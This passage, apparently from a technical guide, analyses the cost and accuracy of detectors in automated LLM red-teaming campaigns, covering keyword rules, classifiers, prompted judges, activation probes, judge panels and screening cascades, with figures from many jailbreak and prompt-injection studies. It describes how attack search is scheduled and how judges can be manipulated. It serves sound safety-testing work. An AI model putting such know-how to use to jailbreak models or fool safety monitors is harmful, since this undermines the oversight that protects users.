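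Systematic testing loses above the bound and can also lose below it. With groups of equal size, the real limit at 90% is only about 2.6. At 99% the general bound is 37, but the real limit never exceeded 7 in simulations with four different distributions of group size.

When groups of inputs vary greatly in size, systematic testing is better than random testing for finding as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 groups each held less than a millionth of the inputs, and random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same time.

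The proof assumes that the set of inputs is finite, that an input that fails once always fails, and that the random tester gives every input an equal chance. It also assumes that the systematic tester knows the groups perfectly and that c stays constant. A language model that samples its words violates the assumption that failures always repeat, and an attacker that learns from earlier attempts violates the assumption that every input has an equal chance.

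Böhme and Paul set aside the oracle problem, which is how to decide whether an output is correct. They include this check in the cost of each test and assume its verdict is correct. Their systematic tester chooses better inputs, while a stronger judge assesses the same inputs more accurately. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for the choice of detector, and 4.1 is not a limit on what a judge may cost.

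Under the cost model, a judge with 95% recall is worth using in place of a detector with 70% recall only if it multiplies the total cost of an attempt and its check by less than the ratio of their recalls, which is 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. The judge multiplies that cost by 5.5 in the $1,200 example and by 1.02 in the agent example.

### What campaigns have cost

Few papers report enough to fill in a and d. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown. In its system, a coding agent rewrites an attack program over many rounds, and three judges from different companies read every prompt and response. *AMT-X* (2026) tests multi-turn attacks on six models. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a search over whole red-teaming systems on rented graphics processors (GPUs). *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers) compares GPTFuzzer,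 the early tool modelled on AFL, with the later PAPILLON.

| Campaign | Total | Attacker | Target | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues, two runs | $41.07 and $74.78 | Negligible | Most of the remainder | 54% to 72% |
| *AMT-X* | $2.80 | 31% | 69% | Not listed |
| *AgenticRed* | $500 to $1,000 | 120 hours on an H100 GPU | 120 hours on an L40 GPU | 120 hours on an A40 GPU |
| Martignago and colleagues, GPTFuzzer | $0.47 | All of it | Ran locally, not priced | Not priced |
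| Martignago and colleagues, PAPILLON | $2.70 | Combined with the second judge | Ran locally, not priced | First judge not priced |

The two runs by Gautam and colleagues cost $115.85 in total, of which about $70 to $76 went to judges. If detection takes a share s of the spending, making it free would multiply the number of attempts by 1/(1 − s), which is 2.2 to 3.6 for these runs. Using one judge instead of three would be a more realistic change, and would allow 1.6 to 1.9 times as many attempts for the same money if the three judges cost about the same. However, each round had a time limit of 300 seconds, so a cheaper judge would have allowed more attempts per round only if it was also faster.

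In the same two runs, the cost of a finding depended heavily on the target. The $41.07 run against moderately protected models produced 579 successful jailbreaks, at about 7 cents each, while the $74.78 run against two better-protected models produced 258, at about 29 cents each.

Reported costs can leave out detection. *AMT-X* reports $0.067 per attack, which covers the attacker and the targets but not the scoring of responses. Martignago and colleagues count only payments to an outside provider. PAPILLON sent fewer queries to the target than GPTFuzzer (6,600 compared with 9,000) but made almost ten times as many paid requests. Some of these went to its second judge and some to writing new attacks for each goal, so the judge's share of the extra cost is unknown.

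*AgenticRed* ran a classifier on an A40 for the whole five-day search, and the rent was the same however many responses the classifier processed. Another verdict costs almost nothing until the GPU reaches full capacity. After that, the tester has to rent a second GPU or run the campaign more slowly. A tester who rents a GPU should treat the rent as a fixed cost, subtract it from B, and use a very small d.

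The price of using a judge also depends on how the tester uses it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is about general model evaluation, but it prices several methods on the same material at September 2026 rates. Comparing texts by embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning, cost a few cents. Having a judge score each answer separately cost $2 to $7, and having it compare answers in pairs cost $55 to $105.

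For agents, the attacker can be the largest expense. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies for hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. To build the library, queries to the target cost about $20, while the attacking model would have cost about $115 without a subscription. *AutoPI* (2026) compares PIMiner with three other attackers on one set of agent tasks. An attempt took 14.4 seconds of GPU time with PIMiner and between 0.6 and 2.9 seconds with the others. One of the others also needed 78 GPU-hours initially, which averages 2.8 seconds for each of its 99,000 attempts.

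Detecting failures in agent tests sometimes takes little of the budget because the failure is an action. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give agents imitation tools and plant a marker that reveals whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction. Fixed patterns also identify dangerous tool calls. When a check like this covers the failure of interest, the tester gets high recall and can spend nearly the whole budget on attempts.

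### Budgets that leave out the detector

Many studies measure the budget in calls to the target. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue for this measure because every attack has to call the target, outsiders can count the calls, and providers limit them. They tested 11 attacks with the same number of calls and found that the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. On a small Llama model, TAP, an attack that uses a language model to refine its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests within 5 calls, while a simpler method that keeps trying random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the simpler method reached 96.0% and TAP reached 91.5%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) likewise warns that differences between multi-turn attacks can reflect the amount of searching rather than the quality of the attack.

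Counting target calls is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it sets d to zero, so an attack that needs a costly judge after every response looks as cheap as one that uses a keyword rule. He and colleagues track calls to the attacking model separately, but not calls to the judge. They note that other researchers add up the computation used by attacker, target and judge, and object that the computation of closed models is hard to estimate. A tester who pays the bills can add up the charges instead.

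### Choosing the order of attacks

A tester can also find more failures for the same money by trying the most promising attacks first. This raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and leaves the detector unchanged. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests the idea with a library of 30 known attacks, making up to five attempts for each harmful request and stopping at the first success.

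The simplest policy tries attacks in order of their past success rates. A second policy gives a language model these rates, along with descriptions of the attacks, the request and the target, and asks it to rank the attacks. A third, called Thompson sampling, starts from the past rates and updates them as results come in. It draws a random value for each attack from the range of success rates that fit the evidence, then sorts the attacks by those values. Attacks with little evidence have wide ranges, so they sometimes rank near the top. The last policy combines the language model's ranking with a running record of successes and failures.

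The results for GPT-5.2 without extra defences were as follows, with tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) given per request.

| Policy | Success on first attempt | Success within five | Attack tokens | Scheduling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36.0% | 77.0% | 3,535 | None |
| Language model's order | 39.0% | 79.0% | 3,357 | 11,885 |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% | 77.6% | 2,426 | None |
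| Language model and running record | 44.0% | 79.8% | 2,446 | 11,885 |

The combined policy had the highest success rate, but choosing the order used almost five times as many tokens as the attacks. Counting all tokens equally, the policy used about 18,000 per successful request, compared with about 3,100 for Thompson sampling. The gap in price is probably smaller, since about 90% of the scheduler's input was repeated text, which providers usually discount. Even so, when attempts are this cheap, a scheduler that needs no language model seems to be better value.

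Past success rates were much less useful after the target's defences changed. When the experimenters put the safety classifier LlamaGuard in front of GPT-5.2, the fixed order succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, Thompson sampling on 25.4%, and the combined policy on 34.6%. With no past rates and no added defence, a random order reached 19% and Thompson sampling 64%.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reports separate token counts for attacks and scheduling but not for judging, even though the schedule depends on the judge's verdicts. The verdicts update the success rates, so an attack that often produces false positives moves up the order. A false positive also stops testing on a request before any real failure has appeared.

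### The effect of falling prices

If all prices fall by the same factor, r/(a + d) rises by that factor for every detector, so the best detector stays the same and the campaign can find rarer failures. After a tenfold fall, the $1,200 campaign has a 61% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure with the judge and a 98% chance with the cheap detector, the same chances it previously had of finding a one-in-100,000 failure.

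If some prices fall more than others, the better choice of detector can change. If only the judge becomes ten times cheaper, at $0.001 a verdict, the budget covers 400,000 attempts, which have a 98% chance of finding the one-in-100,000 failure, the same as with the cheap detector. The judge would then be preferable because it is less likely to have a serious weak spot. Making the cheap detector free would allow only 10% more attempts, because most of the money already goes to the attempts.

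Cheaper models do not reduce the cost of human review. In the earlier example where a person checks every flag, review makes up more than 90% of the cost of an attempt with the cheap detector. Testers in that position gain more from a lower false-positive rate than from lower model prices. Testers who spend the savings from cheaper models on longer agent tasks raise a, which favours the stronger judge.

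### Experiments that come close to testing the model

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to hold total spending fixed and change only the detector. The closest is by Zhang and colleagues, who used seven large models as both attackers and judges and ran all 49 pairings against one target, Kimi K2.6. The choice of attacker explained 73.9% of the variation in the reported failure rate, the choice of judge explained 5.6%, and the pairing explained the remaining 20.5%.

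The small figure for judges is an average, and individual pairings differed widely. When GPT-5.5 was the attacker, the failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge guided the search and scored the results, so the higher rate could reflect more real failures, a broader definition of failure, or both. When the judges scored the same responses to a fixed set of prompts, their rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. The experiment also cannot test the trade-off between price and recall, because all seven judges were strong models and the pairings did not have equal dollar budgets.

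*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a narrower comparison, in which three training runs against the model Qwen3-8B had the same budget and differed only in the signal that rewarded the attacker. The attack success rate was 96% with the paper's own attention-based reward, 88% with a GPT-4 judge's score from 0 to 10, and 82% with a plain success-or-failure signal. Detection quality can therefore change p as well as r, an effect the cost model leaves out. But the training budget did not include the price of each signal, so the result does not show which signal yields the most failures for a given sum.

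A direct test would run the same attacker against the same target on the same budget with each detector, repeating each campaign several times. One trusted detector, preferably with human checks, would then score all the stored responses, including those the campaign's detector had passed as harmless. The experimenters would compare how many distinct failure modes each campaign had correctly flagged. Before a full campaign, testers can run a smaller version of this test. A pilot of a few hundred attempts is enough to measure a and d, and having a strong judge reread a sample of the responses that the cheap detector did not flag may reveal a kind of failure it misses before most of the budget is spent.

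## Choosing a detector

The cost model takes a detector's recall, false-positive rate and price as given, but all three depend on what the detector reads and how it classifies an attempt. The cheapest detectors search the response for a few phrases, and the most expensive are people who read the whole response. Testers with access to the target's internals can also score an attempt before the target generates any text.

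### Keyword rules

A keyword rule searches a response for refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and counts the attempt as a success if it finds none. It takes almost no computing power to run. In tests by Yu and colleagues in 2023, such a rule checked 1,540 responses in less than a second.

The absence of a refusal phrase is poor evidence that a response is harmful. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a prompt requests an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warns parents about the dangers of detergent. A rule that checks only the opening words counts this as a successful attack because the warning doesn't begin with a standard refusal. In the paper's tests, the same rule also counted every incoherent response as a success.

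*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule with a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses that three experts had labelled. The published percentages correspond to 38 harmful responses and 62 harmless ones.

| Detector | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 33 of 38 | 33 of 62 | 66% |
| GPT-4 judge | 33 of 38 | 3 of 62 | 36% |

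Paying for the judge removed most of the false positives but did not improve recall. The sample is small, so the true recall of either detector could be from about 73% to 94%.

Other keyword rules make the opposite mistake and miss harmful responses. Yu and colleagues' rule flagged only 9% of harmless responses, but also only 34% of harmful ones. The difference probably comes from the list of phrases and where the rule looks for them. Some harmful responses include an apology or a warning alongside the forbidden content. A rule that searches the whole text for a long list of phrases will classify these as refusals. A rule that checks only the first few words will flag more of them as harmful, along with many unusually worded refusals.

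### Small classifiers

A small classifier learns from labelled examples to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Yu and colleagues trained one for GPTFUZZER because they thought that, for fuzzing at scale, human labelling was too slow and moderation services and large judges were inaccurate, costly or both.

They put 100 harmful questions into each of 77 jailbreak templates, sent the results to ChatGPT, and labelled all 7,700 responses by hand. A response counted as a failure if it supplied forbidden content, even with a warning attached. Merely adopting the role the template described did not count. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest.

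| Detector (2023) | Recall | False-positive rate | Time for 1,540 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 34% | 9% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13% | 3% | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| ChatGPT as judge | 88% | 12% | 9 minutes 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 8% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Trained RoBERTa | 94% | 3% | 37 seconds |

GPT-4 took about 3.4 seconds to check each response, 140 times as long as RoBERTa. These times are for one response at a time, so sending GPT-4 requests in parallel would narrow the gap, up to the provider's rate limit.

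The comparison gave RoBERTa an advantage because its training data had the same templates and target model as the test, although the test questions were not in that data. GPT-4 had only a written description of the labelling rules. A campaign that used new templates or attacked a different model would be a harder test for RoBERTa.

*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) trained a similar detector on the same labelled responses. An embedding model with fewer than 140 million parameters converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A very small neural network then uses those numbers to classify the response as harmful or harmless. On held-out responses from the same dataset, the detector was more accurate than a GPT-4o judge and 16 times faster.

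Checking responses took an average of 5.7% of JBFuzz's running time, and waiting for the target took 94.1%. With a detector 16 times slower, the whole campaign would have taken about 1.9 times as long. The faster detector therefore less than doubled the number of attempts possible in the same time, because the target's response time had become the main constraint. Gohil acknowledges that the detector produces both false positives and false negatives, but argues that only manual review could rule them out.

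Both classifiers read the response without the question. Yu and colleagues cite this problem in explaining the moderation service's low recall. Advice to gather a skilled team and plan carefully contains nothing toxic, but it is harmful as an answer to someone planning a crime. Without the question, a detector can learn that such advice often follows a jailbreak, but it can't tell whether the advice is harmful in a particular case. RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens, so it cannot detect harm that appears later in the response. Purpura and colleagues add that classifiers of this type struggle with new kinds of harm unless their training data is diverse.

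### Safety classifiers and prompted judges

Developers can also train a language model, usually one with billions of parameters, to label responses. These safety classifiers read the request together with the response and output a short label. A prompted judge reads the same material, but it is a general-purpose model following written instructions. Testers can change its definition of failure by editing the instructions, whereas a trained classifier may need new examples and more training.

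A safety classifier takes one pass through the model and generates very little text. A prompted judge takes more compute if it is a larger model or writes an explanation before its verdict. Purpura and colleagues note that testers often request an explanation because asking for a score alone can limit the judge's reasoning.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared one safety classifier with three prompted judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. The published figures imply that 270 responses were harmful, a true rate of 45%.

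| Detector | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 13 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |

The reported success rate for the same responses could therefore be 3% or 53%, depending on the detector. The classifier found nearly every harmful response but also flagged 52 of the 326 harmless ones. The judges were right about most of the responses they flagged, but two of them missed more than four fifths of the harmful responses. Gao also found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text changed verdicts.

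These results do not show that safety classifiers are generally better than prompted judges. Gao used small open models with an untuned prompt, so a stronger judge or better instructions might give much higher recall. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench's developers assembled these responses to validate it. Gao also cut each response to its first 512 tokens, so none of the four detectors could detect harm that came later.

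The classifier's precision would also be much lower in a campaign with few failures. Its false-positive rate was 16%, so if only 2% of responses were harmful, its precision would fall to 11%.

A classifier's average recall can also hide large differences between attacks. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested the safety classifier LlamaGuard as a defence for a Llama 3 model. LlamaGuard stopped every attack from two methods and none from two others. It might be equally uneven as a detector, although labelling a stored response is a different task from stopping an attack.

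Judges differ widely even when they receive the same instructions. Davis and colleagues asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters whether a response complied with a request. Qwen 3.5 wrongly flagged 3% of generic refusals but missed 74% of substantive harmful responses. Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 38% of the refusals and missed 30% of the harmful responses.

The reported success rate of one known attack ranged from 6% with Qwen as the judge to 88% with Gemma when only the judge model changed. Each figure came from a separate run in which the same model also served as the attack's internal judge, so some of the gap may reflect different attacks. A detailed scoring rubric narrowed the range to 22% to 50%, but for another attack, results with the rubric still ranged from 26% to 92%.

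A judge's instructions also affect how easily it can be misled. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a framework that tests how well judges resist manipulation. It takes a poor answer, alters it to attract a higher score, and checks whether the judge scores it higher or prefers it to a good answer. Robustness depended heavily on both the judge model and the prompt template. No model family was robust throughout, and stronger or reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

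Li and colleagues also tried improving the template by changing one part at a time, such as the judge's role, the criteria or the request for an explanation, and keeping whichever version worked best. The resulting template was more robust than existing ones against several attacks. Testers should therefore treat the prompt as part of the detector and measure the detector's errors again after any change to it.

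RobustJudge tests judgements of quality, such as the grading of translations and code. It doesn't test harm detection, but one result may carry over. In pairwise comparisons, judges failed to choose the good answer about 70% of the time for text summaries, but only about 30% of the time for mathematics, logic and factual recall. Li and colleagues attribute this to the partly subjective criteria for a good summary. Many definitions of harm are also partly subjective.

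Safety classifiers and prompted judges assess text, so they cannot establish whether instructions would work in practice or whether an agent carried out the action it describes. They also miss any failure that their training or prompts define as acceptable.

### Panels of judges

Testers can combine several judges to reduce the effect of one judge's mistakes. The benefit depends on how they combine the verdicts and whether the judges make different errors. Suppose three judges each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If testers count an output as a failure when any judge flags it, recall rises to 99.2%, but the false-positive rate rises to about 14.3%. If they require at least two judges to flag it, recall is 89.6% and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.7%.

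| A response counts as a failure if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two judges flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three judges flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, every voting rule gives the same 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate as a single judge, at three times the cost. Real panels fall between this case and one where the judges' mistakes are independent.

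Xu, Hu and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99 for a judge made of several cooperating models and 0.90 for LlamaGuard, but LlamaGuard was 47 times faster and used one eighteenth as many tokens. If recall differed by the same ratio as F1, the multi-model judge would find more failures per dollar only if it raised the combined cost of an attempt and its check by less than 10%. That is plausible for a long agent task but not for a short text prompt.

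Davis and colleagues use several calls to a single model instead of several judges. Their method avoids asking directly whether a response is harmful:

1. One call reads only the response and reconstructs the request that its content would answer. If the response contains nothing substantive, the method stops and records no failure.
2. Another call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
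3. For each decoy, a new call compares the decoy and the reconstruction with the original request, and chooses the one that matches or neither.
4. The response counts as a failure if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

The method usually makes one call for a refusal, but it makes seven for a substantive response. It therefore makes the fewest calls per response when most responses are refusals, as they are in a typical campaign.

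The method had an average error of about 1% or less on each type of refusal. For the attack whose reported success rate had ranged from 6% to 88%, it narrowed the range to 36% to 48%. Its weakness is recall, since it missed about two fifths of harmful responses. Their content did not reveal enough of the request for the reconstruction to match, and more comparisons would not recover them. Davis and colleagues accept these misses in return for fewer false positives, and they advise against using the method alone to certify that a model is safe.

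### Human reviewers

People can interpret context, apply an unfamiliar policy and notice implications that a classifier was never trained to recognise, but they are by far the slowest option. At 30 seconds per response, one person would need almost 13 hours to review the 1,540 responses in Yu and colleagues' test.

Human labels are the usual standard for measuring other detectors, but they contain errors too. The three experts in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* agreed 93% of the time. In Gao's study, two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 responses, although all 80 turned out to be harmful, which should have made agreement easier. Purpura and colleagues attribute some of the variation between reviewers to fatigue, personal bias and differences in expertise. A reviewer with no training in chemistry cannot tell a working synthesis from a plausible but useless one.

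One way to reduce the cost is to have people review only the disputed cases. In *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026), two safety classifiers labeled every response independently, and human annotators decided the label only when the classifiers disagreed. This concentrates human effort on difficult responses, but nobody reviews a response that both classifiers get wrong.

### Reading the target's internal activity

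A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its response one token at a time. The first stage, called prefill, takes much less compute than generating a full response. It also produces *activations*, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. These contain information about whether the model has recognised a request as harmful. NeuronFuzz uses the activations to score a prompt without generating a response.

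Xu, Roslan and colleagues built a separate detector for each target:

1. They collected 7,000 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, along with 1,000 pairs in which the same jailbreak template contained a harmful request in one prompt and a harmless one in the other. The pairs discourage the detector from treating the template itself as a sign of harm.
2. They ran the prompts through the target and recorded the highest activation of each candidate neuron.
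3. They fitted a simple classifier 100 times, each time on a different random 70% of the data, and kept the neurons that it repeatedly associated with harmful requests.
4. They trained a final classifier on those neurons. It takes a weighted sum of their activations and converts it into an alarm score between 0 and 1.

This took less than 19 minutes per target on average. A high score means the activations resemble those for an openly harmful request, and a low score suggests the target has not recognised the harm. A harmful request with a low score is therefore more promising during a campaign.

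On plain prompts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.969 to 0.999 across five models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed is harder, but on 4,000 harmful requests in unfamiliar templates, successful jailbreaks had average scores of 0.49 to 0.63, while failed ones averaged 0.91 to 0.97.

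For the three models with enough successful jailbreaks, Xu, Roslan and colleagues also sorted the prompts into ten groups by score. Groups with lower scores had higher jailbreak success rates (rank correlations of −0.93 to −0.98). These correlations describe averages over hundreds of prompts, so the score is less reliable for a single prompt. A version that selected neurons by a simpler method still had an AUROC of 0.974 on plain prompts, but its correlation with jailbreak success weakened from −0.96 to −0.74. Good results on plain prompts are therefore not enough to justify using a detector in a campaign.

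The score can also identify likely successes directly, because successful jailbreaks tend to score between harmless prompts and openly harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this method detected 87.9% of successful jailbreaks on average. The negative examples included ordinary harmless requests, which are easy to rule out, so the false-positive rate could be higher in a campaign made up entirely of jailbreak attempts.

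This approach reduces the computation needed for each attempt as well as for each verdict. NeuronFuzz generated one response per discovery, for final verification, while the response-based LLM-Fuzzer generated 180 to 304. The difference in time was much smaller, with NeuronFuzz taking 51 to 73 seconds per discovery and LLM-Fuzzer taking 98 to 134. PAIR, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, generated 16 to 22 responses but took only 43 to 59 seconds. NeuronFuzz still has to process candidate prompts and compute how to change them. These averages exclude failed searches, and NeuronFuzz had fewer of those on most of the models.

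The method requires access to the target's activations, and NeuronFuzz also uses gradients, which show how small changes to the prompt would affect the score. Developers and auditors with the model's weights can get both, but a customer who only sends prompts to a commercial service cannot.

Even with this access, the score does not measure the content of the response. A target that fails to recognise a harmful request may still answer with nonsense or a harmless misunderstanding. Some high-scoring prompts may succeed, but the search will miss these successes if it discards the prompts without generating a response. The detector also cannot catch failures that begin with an innocent request, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusion or revealing another customer's phone number, because the harm is in the response.

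Xu, Hu and colleagues found further gaps in Hidden State Guard, a defence that also reads internal activity. It stopped at least 96% of attacks from most of the methods they tried. But on two target models, it stopped only 32% and 46% of attacks from a multi-turn method, and 20% and 49% from a method that translates requests into other languages.

### Testing detectors on the actual campaign

Published error rates can narrow the choice, but they come from other targets, attacks and definitions of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines how judges are affected by changes in the attack, the model and the data. Before committing most of the budget, a tester can compare the candidates on a few hundred labelled responses:

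1. **Define a failure.** The definition should cover borderline cases, such as a response that includes both a warning and forbidden instructions. Two people should label the responses separately without seeing the detectors' verdicts. If they often disagree, the definition needs work, and small differences between detectors mean little.
2. **Run a pilot.** The tester uses the actual target and attacks, stores every response in full, and runs every candidate detector on the same responses. To include a detector that reads activations, the tester has to record its scores during the pilot and still generate the responses.
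3. **Choose which responses to label.** If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains only about six failures. It is more efficient to label many of the responses that at least one detector flagged, plus a random sample of those that none flagged. The tester then weights the results to reflect the sampling. If people label 200 of 1,800 unflagged responses, for instance, each failure they find represents nine.
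4. **Measure errors by category.** Recall and the false-positive rate should be separate for each kind of harm, and for each kind of attack if there are enough examples. If a detector finds 45 of 50 failures in a simple random sample of them, its true recall is probably between 79% and 96%. If it finds 9 of 10, the range is about 60% to 98%. Testers who adjust a prompt or threshold should do so on one part of the labelled data and measure errors on the rest.
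5. **Compare costs.** The tester calculates each detector's recall per dollar, including the cost of any human review of flagged responses.

The cost of reviewing flags can determine the last step. The keyword rule and the GPT-4 judge in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* had the same recall. At the prices in the earlier $1,200 example, a free keyword rule allows six times as many attempts as the judge. But if real failures are rare and a person reviews every flag at $0.50 each, the judge allows about seven times as many attempts as the keyword rule.

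If a detector that is cheap to run misses nearly all failures in a category that matters, the tester needs a different detector for that category, even if the cheap one is still the best choice for the others. Labelling 400 responses twice, at a minute each, takes about 13 hours, and the tester has to repeat part of this work whenever the target, the attacks or the definition of failure changes substantially.

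## Screening with a cheap detector and confirming with a costly one

A tester can combine two detectors in a *cascade*, where a cheap detector called a *screen* checks every response and a costlier judge checks only the ones the screen flags. SAND's filter saves money in the same way, but it looks for unfamiliar runs of a program rather than signs of harm.

### The procedure

1. Run the screen on every response, and save the full response with its score.
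2. Send every response that scores above a threshold to the judge, together with the request that produced it.
3. Have a person read the responses that the judge confirms.
4. Have a person also read a random sample of the responses that the screen dropped, and a separate sample of those that the judge rejected.
5. If either sample contains a real failure, look for more like it. The tester can lower the threshold or add another screen for that kind of harm, then rescreen the saved responses without paying for new attempts.

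The safest screens remove only responses that contain nothing to judge. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) used fixed rules to label empty responses and short refusals, and sent everything else to a judge with 550 billion parameters. Such rules save little money if the target tends to refuse at length. A screen that scores responses for harm can drop many more, but some of the dropped responses will be real failures.

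### The $1,200 campaign with a cascade

Suppose the cheap detector from the earlier example ($0.0002 a verdict, 70% recall) screens responses for the judge ($0.010 a verdict, 95% recall) and flags 2% of them. Each attempt still costs $0.002 before detection. Confirming the flagged responses adds an average of 0.02 × $0.010 = $0.0002 per attempt, which brings the total to $0.0024. The budget covers 500,000 attempts, compared with 100,000 when the judge is run on every response.

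The campaign finds a failure only if both detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, their joint recall is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the campaign has a 96% chance of finding the one-in-100,000 failure, slightly below the 98% for the cheap detector alone. The judge is still worth paying for because it removes false alarms. The cheap detector flags about 10,000 harmless responses, and if the judge also flags 1% of them, a person has to read about 100 false alarms alongside about 3 real failures.

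The judge's false-positive rate may be much higher than usual on these 10,000 responses, because the first detector has already wrongly flagged all of them. If the two detectors tend to make the same errors and the judge wrongly flags 20% of the responses, there will be 2,000 false alarms to read. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 17 hours instead of 50 minutes.

The last column of this table shows what happens if the $1,200 must also pay a person $0.50 to read each false alarm.

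| Setup | Attempts | False alarms | Chance of finding the failure | Chance if the budget includes review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone, flagging 2% | 545,000 | 10,900 | 98% | 50% |
| Judge alone, flagging 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 61% | 49% |
| Cascade, judge passes 1% of false flags | 500,000 | 100 | 96% | 96% |
| Cascade, judge passes 20% of false flags | 500,000 | 2,000 | 96% | 84% |

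Shared errors mainly affect the number of false alarms. They have little effect on joint recall, which must lie between 65% and 70% with these two detectors.

A cascade does not suit every campaign. Let a be the cost of an attempt, s the cost of screening it, d the cost of a judge's verdict and f the share of responses that the screen flags. Adding the screen improves the chance of finding a rare failure only if the screen's recall is above

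(a + s + fd) / (a + d).

In this example the screen needs a recall of more than 20%, which it easily achieves. In the earlier agent example, attempts cost $2 and verdicts $0.05, so the screen would need a recall of 98%, and the judge should read everything instead.

### Setting the screen's threshold

Most screens produce a score, and the tester decides how high it must be before the judge reads the response. Suppose responses with a certain score have a probability p of being real failures. If r is the judge's recall, V the cost of missing a failure and C the cost of a confirmation, the judge should read those responses when

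p > C / (rV).

If a missed failure costs $100 and a verdict costs $0.010, the judge should read any response with at least a 1 in 9,500 chance of being a failure. C should also include the cost of the time people spend on false alarms. If the judge passes 20% of harmless responses to a person, and each review costs $0.50, C rises to $0.11 and the minimum probability rises to about 1 in 860.

A fixed budget implies a price for a missed failure, which few testers can state directly. The cascade above finds the rare failure 3.3 times on average for $1,200, or once per $360. Confirmation should cost no more than that per failure found, so the judge should read anything with more than about a 1 in 34,000 chance of being this failure. The next table applies this rule to a screen with invented recall figures and leaves out the cost of human review.

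| Responses flagged | Screen's recall | Attempts | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 533,000 | 92% |
| 2% | 70% | 500,000 | 96% |
| 5% | 82% | 444,000 | 97% |
| 20% | 92% | 286,000 | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 98,000 | 61% |

When the tester raises the share of responses flagged from 2% to 5%, about 1 in 25,000 of the extra responses is a failure, so the judge should read them. Between 5% and 20%, only 1 in 150,000 is. The results vary little across the middle of the table, so the tester does not need to find the exact optimum. Flagging slightly too many responses is probably better than flagging too few, because the pilot may have missed some kinds of failure.

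A threshold designed for a deployed product is likely to be too high for a red-teaming campaign. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that run on a model's activations, to detect requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. When choosing thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since attacks are rare and false alarms affect ordinary users. A screen's false alarms only use extra computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, so a red-teaming screen can have a much lower threshold.

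Kramár and colleagues also tested cascades with two thresholds. They used the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and sent the inputs in between to a Gemini model. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The upper threshold is less useful in a campaign where failures are rare, because even the highest-scoring responses may be mostly false alarms.

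The threshold for sending a response to the judge should also be separate from the threshold for reporting a failure. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the documentation for a red-teaming toolkit, describes a judge that scores attacks from 0 to 1. The default threshold for a breach is 0.3, a score that means the target engaged with the attack or leaked something without committing the violation. This threshold is sensible for choosing which responses to examine more closely, but using it to report breaches includes partial failures in the success rate. Testers can raise it to 0.7 to count only substantial failures.

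### Checking what the screen drops

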